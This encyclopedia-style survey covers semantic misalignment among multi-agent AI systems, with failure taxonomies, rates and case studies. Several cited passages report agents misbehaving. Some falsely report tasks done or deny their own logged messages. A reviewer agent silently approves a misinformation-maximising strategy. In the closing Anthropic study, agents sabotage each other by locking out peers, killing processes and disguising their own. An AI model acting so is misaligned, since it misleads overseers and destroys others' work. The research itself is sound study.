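# Semantic Misalignment Between AI Agents

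## What it means for agents to read one instruction differently

Semantic misalignment between AI agents is a failure in which two or more agents act on different meanings of the same instruction or term. An agent here is a language model that uses tools, such as a database or a mail server, to carry out a task in several steps. When several agents work on one job, each has to decide which actions the instructions call for, and they may decide differently. They may then undo or duplicate one another's work, even if each interpreted the instructions sensibly.

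Suppose a company is about to move its customer database to a new system, and a manager tells each of three agents to "clean up inactive customer accounts before the migration". One agent deletes every account unused for 90 days. Another archives accounts unused for a year, which removes them from the live database but lets staff restore them later. The third emails the owners of dormant accounts with an offer to win them back.

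Deletion and archiving conflict because an account unused for a year is also unused for 90 days, so every account due for archiving is also due for deletion. If the deletion runs first, the archiving agent finds no accounts that old and can truthfully report that it has finished. Deletion also conflicts with the emails, since a customer who accepts the offer has no account to return to. Archiving and emailing conflict less severely. A returning customer has to wait for staff to restore the record, and anyone who logs in because of the email is no longer inactive, so the correct list of accounts to archive depends on how quickly people respond. The agents also duplicate work. All three search the login records for inactive accounts when one search would be enough, and two of them remove the same accounts, those unused for a year, from the live database.

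Each agent can defend its choice. Deleting leaves less personal data to move, archiving is reversible, and emailing customers may bring some back, which also reduces the number of inactive accounts. The manager's instruction doesn't define what counts as inactive or what cleaning up involves. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it gives them, and hypothesizes that arguments vary much more from run to run. Anyone reading the log will notice if one agent deletes accounts and another emails customers, because they call different tools. A cutoff of ninety days instead of a year is harder to notice, because only one number differs in otherwise identical queries.

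The meaning an agent settles on, as its actions show it, is its *reading* of the instruction.

### What an agent has to go on

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. The model only produces output. Ordinary software around it, called the *harness*, turns that output into tool calls and feeds the results back. The *context* is all the input the model has when it makes a decision: the prompt, files, messages and tool results. An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents, called its subagents. The *principal* is the person or organisation an agent acts for, which in the accounts case is the company.

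Reid and colleagues count each running copy of an agent as a separate agent because each copy has its own context. In *Semantic Consensus*, Acharya (2026) describes agent $i$ as combining the shared objective $O$ with its own context $C_i$ into an interpretation $I_i(O, C_i)$, which yields a planned sequence of actions. Because $C_i$ can differ between agents, nothing ensures that two agents plan alike unless their contexts match in every respect relevant to the task, or the objective is complete enough that they don't need context to interpret it.

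People seldom write complete objectives. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 exchanges between users and coding agents and found that 56% of the opening instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful follow-up requirements from the project itself. Agents therefore routinely fill gaps from context, which becomes a problem when several agents fill the same gap from different contexts.

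### Why copies of one model diverge

Copies of one model share all their training, but they may still fill a gap in an instruction differently. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using a guessing game. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, guesses which. A right guess scores 10 points and a wrong one scores minus 10. Alice can switch a lamp on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Nobody has said what the lamp stands for, so players with no prior agreement do best to remove the wall and take a certain net score of 5.

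Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, switched the lamp on for a cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the lit lamp to mean a dog, and each model's reasoning presented its own choice as the natural one. Pairing a model with a copy of itself did not reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro kept to one convention and so coordinated with itself. GPT-5.2 did worse when the prompt told it that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it then removed the wall in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%, and switched the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not infer the animal from the lamp. Results for newer models were mixed. More reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pay for the certain option more often, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. The game is poor evidence about how often agents diverge on ordinary instructions, because a lamp with no agreed meaning is an extreme case,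 but it does weaken the idea that identical models share a convention by default.

Differences in the prompt are the most obvious cause. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) point out that different system prompts (standing instructions to the model), extra training or separately timed updates can each shift how a model uses a term. In their example, one agent applies "flag high-risk cases" to any concern and another only to severe ones. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) compared paraphrases and synonyms with equally severe changes to layout, order and irrelevant detail, across ten models and 1,530 questions. Paraphrases and synonyms made answers inconsistent almost 20 percentage points more often than the other changes did. The first action usually stayed the same, but the reasoning diverged from the second step on, so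 a check on how each agent begins would miss the difference. An orchestrator that rewords the manager's instruction for each subagent introduces this kind of variation.

An agent's role also affects how it reads an instruction. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that put the objective of their role above the overall task. An agent whose prompt gives it the job of customer retention will readily take "clean up" to mean something other than deletion.

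Agents can also read an instruction differently because they have seen different files. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an industrial platform on which nothing made agents share one version of the domain's definitions, so one agent could work from version 1 of the plant's station hierarchy while another worked from version 2. Agents could also refer to the same area as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". In the accounts case, two agents could differ just because one opened a privacy notice that mentions 90 days and the other opened a retention policy that mentions a year.

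Earlier steps compound these differences. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that repeated runs of one task begin from the same environment, but once they diverge, their later actions respond to different conditions. Long runs also force agents to condense what came before. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives an example in which "do not delete outside auth" (the login code) becomes "clean up irrelevant files", which comes close to inviting the deletions that the original instruction prohibited.

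Finally, identical contexts can lead to different actions by chance, because a model usually picks each piece of its output at random, weighted by probability. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required looking things up. The average number of distinct action sequences per ten runs ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of these sequences reflect the same reading, since two runs can search in a different order and reach the same answer. Still, not all of the variation is harmless. Models were right 82–87% of the time on questions where they took at most two distinct paths and 41–65% of the time where they took four or more, although harder questions explain much of that gap.

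Agents can also read an instruction differently because they run on different models. In one task from *No More, No Less* (2026), three leading agents read the same text, which contained a useful hint and an instruction that the user had not given. All three used the hint, and all but Claude Opus 4.7 also followed the instruction.

### Four failures that look the same

Agents can take conflicting actions even when they read an instruction the same way. The basic test for different readings is to add a one-sentence definition to the instruction and run the agents again. In this example, the sentence could define an inactive account as one with no login for a year, and cleaning up as archiving it without deleting anything or contacting anyone. If the conflict then disappears over several runs, different readings caused it; a single run without conflict could be chance. All three agents may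 still archive the same accounts, because the definition specifies the work but not who does it.

**Lack of skill.** Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, ran a closely related test. In each of 40 tasks, three teams had made, reverted and reapplied changes to one shared setting, and a model had to name the current version. It got all 40 right when it could see the last event. When Heng hid that event, three different histories produced identical logs, and the model got 12 to 17 right, about what guessing among three would give. Longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes made no significant difference. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

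Heng also proves why reasoning cannot help there. Let $C(x)$ be the set of valid actions in situation $x$, and take all the situations that fit what the agent can see. A rule that always picks a valid action exists exactly when these sets have an action in common:

$$\bigcap_{x} C(x) \neq \emptyset$$

If there are $k$ such situations and their valid actions do not overlap at all, the best random guess succeeds with probability $1/k$. The theorem carries over to the manager's line by treating each possible intention as a situation. Deleting, archiving and emailing are each right under only one intention. Drawing up a list and asking the manager is acceptable under all three, so it can succeed where more thinking can't. And several agents guessing are worse off than one: if three agents chose independently and evenly among three readings, all of them would match only one time in nine. (Copies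 of one model share habits, so they should match more often than that.)

An agent that lacks the skill fails even with the definition in its context. For example, it might mix up the day and month in login dates and archive the wrong accounts.

**Out-of-date information.** The sentence that fixed the problem in Heng's earlier example stated an event and defined nothing, so the kind of sentence that fixes a problem matters. In another of Heng's examples, a cost agent holds a quote for a steel beam from version 3 of a design. The design changes in version 4, and an order based on the old quote would pay for a beam that no longer exists. No word in this example has two meanings. The test for out-of-date information is to refresh the data that every agent sees without changing the instruction. If an agent archived a customer who logged in this morning because it was using last night's export,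 fresh data fixes the problem. An out-of-date copy of the definitions is a borderline case, but it seems best to count it as semantic misalignment because the agents then differ over a meaning.

Up-to-date facts will not always be enough for agents to understand each other. *CollabSim* (2026) questioned agents during joint tasks, and in three of four tasks their answers agreed most on the state of the task and least on what their partner was trying to do.

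Two agents can receive orders that are clear but incompatible. For example, the legal department tells one agent to delete accounts after 90 days, and the finance department tells another to keep every account for seven years. The test is whether one careful person with full information could carry out all the orders. If not, defining the terms won't resolve the conflict, and someone with authority has to choose between the orders.

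In **deliberate disobedience**, an agent settles on the intended meaning but acts against it. *The Shadow Self* (2026) similarly distinguishes malfunction from misaligned values, and treats misuse by people as a further category. To test for deliberate disobedience, one can put the definition in the agent's context, have the agent restate the order before acting, and compare the restatement with what it does. If the restatement is correct and the agent can do comparable tasks, neither misunderstanding nor lack of skill explains the departure. This is the weakest of the tests, because the restatement may have little to do with whatever produced the action.

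### The names in use

Researchers have not settled on a name for this failure, and most existing names also cover other failures. *Inter-agent misalignment* is a category in MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. *ToMAS* (2026) explains it as agents failing to track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions, and *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) includes in it breakdowns in information flow, conflicting assumptions and lost context. The category is broader than agents reading one instruction differently, because it also covers cases where an agent never receives a message.

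*Semantic divergence* is a closer term. Reid and colleagues use it for organisations whose agents share field names, status flags or units but attach different operational meanings to them. Schoenegger and colleagues use it for two agents that apply one term differently to the same events. Both uses are about vocabulary, so they are somewhat narrower than differing readings of a whole instruction. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) instead measures how far repeated runs of a single agent diverge from one another after starting from the same history.

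Acharya's term *Semantic Intent Divergence* refers to inconsistent interpretations of a shared objective, but its formal definition depends only on the result. Two plans diverge if their combined effect contradicts itself, breaks the business process or violates policy. One of Acharya's examples fits semantic misalignment reasonably well: a support agent closes a complaint with a refund while a compliance agent puts the same customer's account on hold. In another, one agent allocates 50 units of stock and a second allocates 40, from an inventory of 60. Those two agents may understand "allocate" identically, and a shared definition would not fix the 30-unit shortage.

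*Semantic drift* usually means change over time or along a chain of agents. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses the term for one agent's output moving away from the original task. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for the meaning lost as a product report passes through three agents and becomes an advertisement. Drift can cause semantic misalignment if two agents drift apart, but a single agent can drift too.

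A few related terms concern the gap between an agent and the person instructing it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses *interpretation-level misalignment* for cases where an agent commits to one reading of a vague request without asking. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) distinguishes failing to do what a developer said from failing to infer what the developer meant. By contrast, Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as Black Box*, use *meaning-level misalignment* for researchers' own loose use of words like "cooperation" and "coordination".

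In *Position*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) use *agreement* to mean mutual understanding and coherent behaviour among agents, and *alignment* to mean an agent's conformity to outside objectives such as human intentions. Three agents that all delete accounts after 90 days are in agreement, but they are misaligned with a manager who wanted the accounts archived.

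## How often it happens, and how it shows in records of agent runs

A company whose account clean-up went wrong would start with the log, which records every message, tool call and result in the run. The log shows signs when agents interpret "clean up" differently, but it shows much the same signs when they merely lose track of one another. Each sign therefore needs a second look before concluding that the instruction was the cause.

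Repeated work is the easiest sign to search for, because software can count it. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) defines a rate that works on any log listing who finished which task:

$$\text{duplicate-work rate} = \frac{\text{completions of tasks already completed}}{\text{all completions}}$$

If the accounts log lists 1,000 removals, and 300 of them are for accounts that another agent had already removed, the rate is 30%. A high rate can also occur when agents agree about what to do but haven't seen each other's latest work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which two coding agents were improving libexpat, a software library, and submitted the same change two minutes apart. They agreed completely about what to do, but one had read the shared log of attempts only at the start of its session, before the other submitted. One agent then posted a note claiming the next piece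 of work, but they overlapped again because the note could help only if the other agent looked again. So it's worth checking when each agent last read the shared record.

When an agent doesn't ask a question, the log has no entry for it. A reader can find the omission by looking for the first tool call that contains a value nobody supplied. For example, if a query uses a 90-day cutoff that no earlier message or file mentions, the agent chose the number itself when it could have asked.

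Ignored messages take more care to identify. An agent may act as if it never received a warning because the sender withheld it, the recipient disregarded it, or the harness trimmed it from the recipient's context. The log contains a sent message only in the last two cases, and telling those apart requires the exact input the model had when it acted.

Contradictory results are often missing from the final report. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) tracks conflicting claims through a run, recording which agents read them, which agents passed them on and whether the final report mentions the discrepancy. Developers commonly have subagents return condensed summaries to the orchestrator, and a conflict can be lost at that step. If one agent counts 4,000 inactive accounts and another counts 1,100, the orchestrator may report only that the inactive accounts have been dealt with. The discrepancy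 can still be found by comparing the subagents' own outputs.

### What MAST counts

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count such failures. It introduces MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. To build the taxonomy, annotators read more than 150 logs from five systems without a fixed list of failures, wrote down what went wrong, and grouped their notes into types. Three of them then labelled the same five logs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.24. Rewriting the definitions over several rounds raised it to 0.88. The team also built an automatic judge on OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77 and made it practical to label far more runs.

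The current dataset has 1,642 runs from seven systems. These are the 14 failure modes, with each one's share of all the labels:

| Failure mode | What the log shows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **44.2%** |
| Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | An agent does another role's job | 1.5% |
| Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
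| Loss of conversation history | An agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Work continues after it should stop | 12.4% |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.3%** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts for no reason | 2.2% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or missing information | 6.8% |
| Task derailment | Work moves away from the objective | 7.4% |
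| Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it was told | 1.9% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5%** |
| Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
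| Incorrect verification | A check passes a faulty result | 9.1% |

Many people still quote a figure of about 37% for inter-agent misalignment. It comes from an April 2025 version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which covered just over 200 runs and put the category at 36.94%. The version published at the NeurIPS conference that year uses the larger dataset, but Liu (2026) still gave 36.94% in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* in June 2026. *Maat* (2026), a paper on checking agents' work against contracts, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes to avoid mixing versions. The difference between versions matters here because the share for failing to ask for clarification fell from 11.65% to 6.8%, a drop about as large as that of the whole category.

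### Are a third of failures misunderstandings?

The data doesn't support reading the 32.3% figure to mean that about a third of failed runs involved a misunderstanding between two agents.

The percentages are shares of labels, and one run can carry several labels. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalysed the same dataset by run and found at least one label of any kind in 75.3% of runs. It found at least one inter-agent label in 53.3%, which is much higher than the category's one-third share of labels. But the dataset includes successful runs, so a label doesn't mean that the run failed or that the labelled behaviour caused a failure.

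The larger problem is that many of the failures in this category don't require a second agent. In the most common one, reasoning-action mismatch, an agent might conclude that an account is active and then delete it, without having misunderstood anyone. Derailment and conversation resets can also happen to a lone agent. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) used MAST to describe the failures of single agents diagnosing faults in IT systems. The two modes that always involve a second agent, withholding information and ignoring input, together make up less than 3% of labels. Failing to ask for clarification is closest to semantic misalignment, since an agent that doesn't ask has to choose an interpretation. However, the unclear instruction may have come from the user, and other agents may not have interpreted it differently.

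*ToMAS* gives a more direct check. It re-examined runs with inter-agent labels, looking for an agent that had misjudged what another agent knew or intended. From an initial set of 423 such runs, it set aside 258 from mathematics tasks, in which a model works with a "proxy" that only executes code and so has no knowledge or intentions to misjudge. Among 242 runs then coded from other systems, 39 (16%) were clear cases and another 21 were ambiguous. In one clear case, a supervisor agent was working with account passwords while the agent operating Spotify needed an access token. *ToMAS* looked for cases that could be turned into test questions with definite answers, which probably excluded some real misunderstandings, so 16% is a rough lower figure for these systems.

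The 32.3% figure isn't an upper limit either, because annotators can put semantic misalignment in other categories. If the manager wanted accounts archived and an agent deleted them, an annotator could reasonably call that disobeying the task specification. If two agents each searched the login records because each thought the search was its job, the label might be step repetition.

The systems are also old. They include MetaGPT and ChatDev, which simulate the roles in a software company, and they ran on models such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama. One of the seven, OpenManus, passes no instructions between agents, according to *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*.

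### Newer counts

More recent papers report different mixes of failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST's 14 failure modes to failed runs in which an agent could consult a stronger model. The dominant errors were incorrect verification and ignored input, which accounts for under 2% of the labels in MAST's own data. Ignored input was common on software repair tasks when something other than the agent decided when it should consult the stronger model, and much rarer on a second benchmark. This roughly fits the idea that the mix of failures depends on how agents communicate, and it makes me doubt that any single percentage describes multi-agent systems in general. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some modes, such as a lost shared conversation, no longer apply when agents have separate owners and separate records.

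*MASIF* (2026) is larger, with 1,828 runs, but 1,048 of them come from MAST's dataset, so it is only partly a new sample. Its more useful result is that both automatic judges and careful human readers can miss many failures. A judge built on Gemini 3.1 Pro checked each run step by step, and two people then audited 45 of the runs. Together they found 21 failures that the judge had missed, only five of which both people had found independently.

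### What failed debates add

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of three, five or seven models that answered the same question over several rounds. After the first round, each model saw the others' answers and explanations before revising its own. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that had gone beyond one round.

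Persistent wrong framing separated failed debates from successful ones better than any other error. Agents making this error keep to a mistaken interpretation or line of reasoning after a correction or an alternative has appeared. This error occurred in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, whereas ordinary reasoning errors occurred in 35% of each group. Part of the gap comes from the method, because the model that labelled failed debates was told they had failed, while the one that labelled successful debates was not told the outcome. Pitre and colleagues therefore interpret only large gaps, such as this one.

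In persistent wrong framing, though, the agents mostly share one bad reading rather than hold different ones. The taxonomy labels different readings separately, as "interpretation mismatch between agents", and that label appears in only 98 of the 3,211 failed debates (3%). Agents also recovered from these mismatches more easily than from most other errors.

I don't think the 3% carries over to divided work. In a debate, everyone answers the same question and sees everyone else's answer, so a difference in interpretation has a good chance of being noticed in the next round. But three agents cleaning up accounts may never see one another's queries. Pitre and colleagues say that their data does not fully capture software development or work in which agents interact mainly through files and tools.

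The difficulty of changing an interpretation once agents have started to build on it should carry over to other settings. Someone checking a log should therefore look at both whether a correction arrived and what the agent did afterwards. A mistake in the log of a failed run is easy to find but may have had nothing to do with the failure, since 91% of the 500 successful debates also contained at least one error.

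### Agents sharing real tools

Evidence from agents working in shared, long-lived environments is less tidy. The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, gives 27 agents their own virtual computers, a group chat, email and shared documents, and has them pursue common goals for eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports Kozobarich's observations of the project as an outsider. After every 40 actions, an agent must decide what to keep in its memory file, and it condenses the file when it grows too long. Incomplete notes can lead the agent to repeat work. The agents also wrote handover guides and lists of lessons learned, but they rarely reread them and learned the same lessons again.

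The agents also had trouble with the meaning of "done". Given an open-ended goal, some declared it complete without checking whether the result was any good. At other times they kept expanding the goal. When asked to think of uses for a tool that hires people for physical tasks, they went from a scavenger hunt to a worldwide scheme in five minutes, adding buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Kozobarich reports no rates, and the Village is not a controlled experiment, so these cases show that such failures occur with real tools but give little evidence of how often.

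An agent's account of what happened in a run is weak evidence, even when the agent has access to the record. In one game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur. When another agent pointed this out, Sonnet denied it, and kept denying it after a third agent produced the timestamped record. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

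Researchers have counted some narrower kinds of interference. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) took pairs of code changes that agents proposed to the same project over the same period and tried to merge them. Version-control software found overlapping edits in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different products. These are conflicts in the text of files, and the agents in a pair may have been working on unrelated requests, with no shared instruction to interpret differently.

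Simulations allow closer measurement of duplicated effort. In *MECoBench* (2026), where agents move through a simulated environment and handle objects, the highest duplicate-grab rate for a pair of agents was 21.9%. Another model reached 57.4% with five agents. Communication reduced these conflicts for most models. That reduction is at least as consistent with agents failing to track who is doing what as with agents disagreeing about the task.

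Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed issue reports from 21 projects and narrowed them to 944 that concerned multi-agent behaviour. Problems of orchestration and execution were the most common. In one, a manager agent passed a structured record to a tool that expected plain text, and the software rejected it. This format mismatch produced an error message that somebody could report. If the manager had sent plain text containing the wrong cutoff date, the tool would have accepted it, so I expect issue trackers to undercount cases where agents interpret the same message differently.

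### What is known of the true rate

None of these sources measures how often agents given the same instruction act on different readings of it. MAST counts a broader category in old systems, the label used for the debates is narrower and applies to a different kind of work, and the field counts include overlaps from any cause. Because *ToMAS* found so few clear cases, I would guess that differing readings explain a minority of the failures labelled as inter-agent misalignment, but I wouldn't estimate a rate for current systems.

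Any number would also need a unit. If each handoff between agents goes wrong independently with probability $q$, the chance that a run with $h$ handoffs contains at least one failure is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^h$$

If 7% of handoffs fail, about 52% of runs with ten handoffs will have at least one failure. The rate per run can therefore look alarming even when most handoffs succeed, and it will rise as systems hand off work more often, even if the agents get no worse. Calculating the rate per handoff requires logs that show when work changed hands. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* had to exclude the 597 AG2 runs, over a third of MAST's dataset, because 95% of their logs show no change of speaker.

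Better logs would still leave it uncertain how an agent interpreted an instruction, because a log records what the agent did, and several interpretations can lead to the same action. Suppose an agent told to archive inactive accounts archives only those unused for a year. It may have taken "inactive" to mean a year without a login, or it may have taken it to mean 90 days and either started with the oldest accounts or hit a limit on how many records it could process. Its written reasoning might help, but agents often do something different from what they write, and this reasoning-action mismatch is the largest inter-agent failure mode in MAST. Rerunning the job with the missing definition added would help settle the question, but that requires a copy of the data from before the first run, which a company that kept only the log doesn't have.

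## What harm follows when agents act on incompatible readings

Often the only harm is extra work. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code) that could start subagents, and read all 1,062 runs for coordination failures. In one run, Kimi Code was rebuilding a library for handling files. The subagent writing the code returned file permissions as a whole number, while the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". This and similar mismatches caused nine failures in the first combined test, and the main agent then had to reconcile the code and the tests. Such a mismatch does more damage if an agent has already deleted something.

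### Actions that nobody can undo

In the accounts example, the damage depends partly on which agent acts first. Staff can still restore accounts archived before the deletion ran, but if the deletion runs first, the disagreement about the cutoff causes data loss.

Agents that share files overwrite one another's work fairly often. Li and colleagues labelled 804 coordination failures, and in 213 of them (26.5%) agents changed the same or related files at once without coordinating. Only five occurred because agents hadn't agreed on how two parts should fit together, as with the file permissions. Most of the damage in these runs therefore probably didn't start with a difference in meaning, but such a difference can also cause damage through shared files.

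Attempts to repair the damage can make it worse. In a bug report for the coding tool Cursor, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a user describes subagents overwriting one another's edits in a shared folder. The recovery then reset the folder, which erased earlier work not yet saved to the project's history.

A larger case involved ordinary automation and no AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains a fault that disrupted Amazon's cloud services in Northern Virginia for more than 14 hours in October 2025. Independent copies of a program kept a database service's network addresses up to date by applying successive plans. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays. A second copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The first copy then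 overwrote the new plan with its old one, which the second copy deleted even though it was now in use. This left the service with no addresses and prevented any copy from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

The cause was out-of-date information, but two readings of "inactive" could lead to the same sequence of events. The deleting agent might check at nine o'clock that nobody is using the old accounts, and the emailing agent might start inviting their owners back at ten. A single check before the work starts can't detect what another agent does later.

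### When no single step is at fault

*claude code ate my repo* describes a commit (a saved set of changes) that deleted 876 files from a code repository while ten Claude Code sessions were open on it. Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the session that made the commit was working on something else. The sessions all shared the file in which Git, the version-control program, lists what the next commit will contain. Claude traced the problem by reading the transcripts of its own sessions.

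Failures caused by differing readings can be harder to trace, because each agent may have done its work correctly as it understood it. One way to find the step that caused a failure is to change a step and see whether the run then succeeds. In the accounts example, the agents' conflict would disappear if the first agent archived or if the second deleted, so this test can't show which agent was wrong. That depends on what the manager meant, which the log doesn't contain.

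*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) finds that coding agents working alone mostly fail because their code doesn't do what the tests require, while agents working in parallel mostly fail when their work is combined. In 58% of the parallel failures that the paper classes as contradictory, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no combination of the halves passed the joint tests. Nearly all of these also produced a merge conflict, which would alert someone to the problem but wouldn't show which half should change.

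An agent's own report may conceal the failure. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran agents with email, chat and broad control of their own machines for two weeks in February 2026, while researchers tried to break them. Several agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. One agreed to delete an email but had no tool for doing so. It reset its email client instead, announced that the reset was complete, and lost access to its mail. If a second agent had been waiting for the deletion, it would have had no reason to doubt that message.

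### Safeguards that each agent leaves to another

An agent may also skip a precaution because it assumes another agent is taking it. The agent deleting accounts might suppose someone has made a backup, since a migration is about to start. The same can happen when agents read a term differently. If one agent flags only severe cases as "high-risk", another may treat every unflagged case as safe.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that when a manager agent split a job into parts, constraints it hadn't written into a subtask tended to be lost. In one run, a team was building a system to recommend news articles from a set that included misinformation. The agent writing the evaluation script chose a strategy that maximised misinformation, and asked the agent responsible for ranking to approve it. The ranking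 agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the request without mentioning the inconsistency, so the review didn't reveal that the two agents had incompatible ideas of what the system should do.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause of such failures and a remedy. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager split the work among eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at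 least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

Teams of Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than Mythos Preview did alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which people in a group are less likely to act on a problem that each would deal with alone. Coders in a team kept to their own modules. They were less likely to run the combined program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Those that did discover it were less likely to try to fix it.

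To test this explanation, they estimated how much safer each arrangement was than the plain team, and then estimated it again while holding constant whether any agent had tested the program, found harm or attempted a fix. If $g_0$ is the first estimate and $g_3$ the second, those three behaviours account for a share of the gain equal to

$$\frac{g_0 - g_3}{g_0}$$

For a single agent on the sepsis task, the gain fell from 24.1 points to 3.9, so the behaviours account for 84% of the original gain. The table gives average gains over the plain team across five Claude models, including on a second task, a news recommender like the one above.

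| Arrangement | Gain, sepsis (points) | Share accounted for, sepsis | Gain, news (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |

The project manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. A group chat let agents raise concerns but gave nobody the job of looking for them, so whether it helped depended on how the model used it. With a chat, Mythos Preview teams gained 54 points on the sepsis task, while Opus 4.6 teams lost about 3. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped.

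For the safety specification, the project manager wrote down what the whole system had to achieve for safety and gave the document to every coder before work began. Agents didn't test more often or find more problems, but they seem to have made more cautious choices within their own modules. Of these remedies, the specification comes closest to defining an ambiguous term, since every agent starts from the same statement of what counts as safe.

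The case for a lead is weaker on the news task, where naming one without a specification gained less than a group chat did. Responsibility also explains less on that task, accounting for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. Even on the sepsis task, the shares in the table don't prove cause, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the testing and fixing. The model that labelled those behaviours had been told how each run turned out, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support every positive label with a quotation. All five models were Claude models, and Shen and colleagues didn't find a consistent gap between teams and single agents in the GPT models they tried.

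### Three migrations of one backend

The agents in these teams were too slow to interfere with one another's work, whereas those in Anthropic's study *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) interfered far too readily.

In each episode, Anthropic told three copies of one Claude model to migrate the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) from Python to another language. Each copy had its own virtual machine, and the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could reach. Anthropic gave each copy a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and didn't tell it that the others existed. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes for each model. They say behaviour seen in real deployments inspired the set-up, but give no details of that behaviour.

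Every model tested soon interpreted the other agents' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents while protecting its own work. The agents cut off one another's access, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. Their attacks became more aggressive as an episode went on.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by *force* if one agent locked the others out, and by *passivity* if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a *truce* if all three agreed on a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining episodes were *unsettled*.

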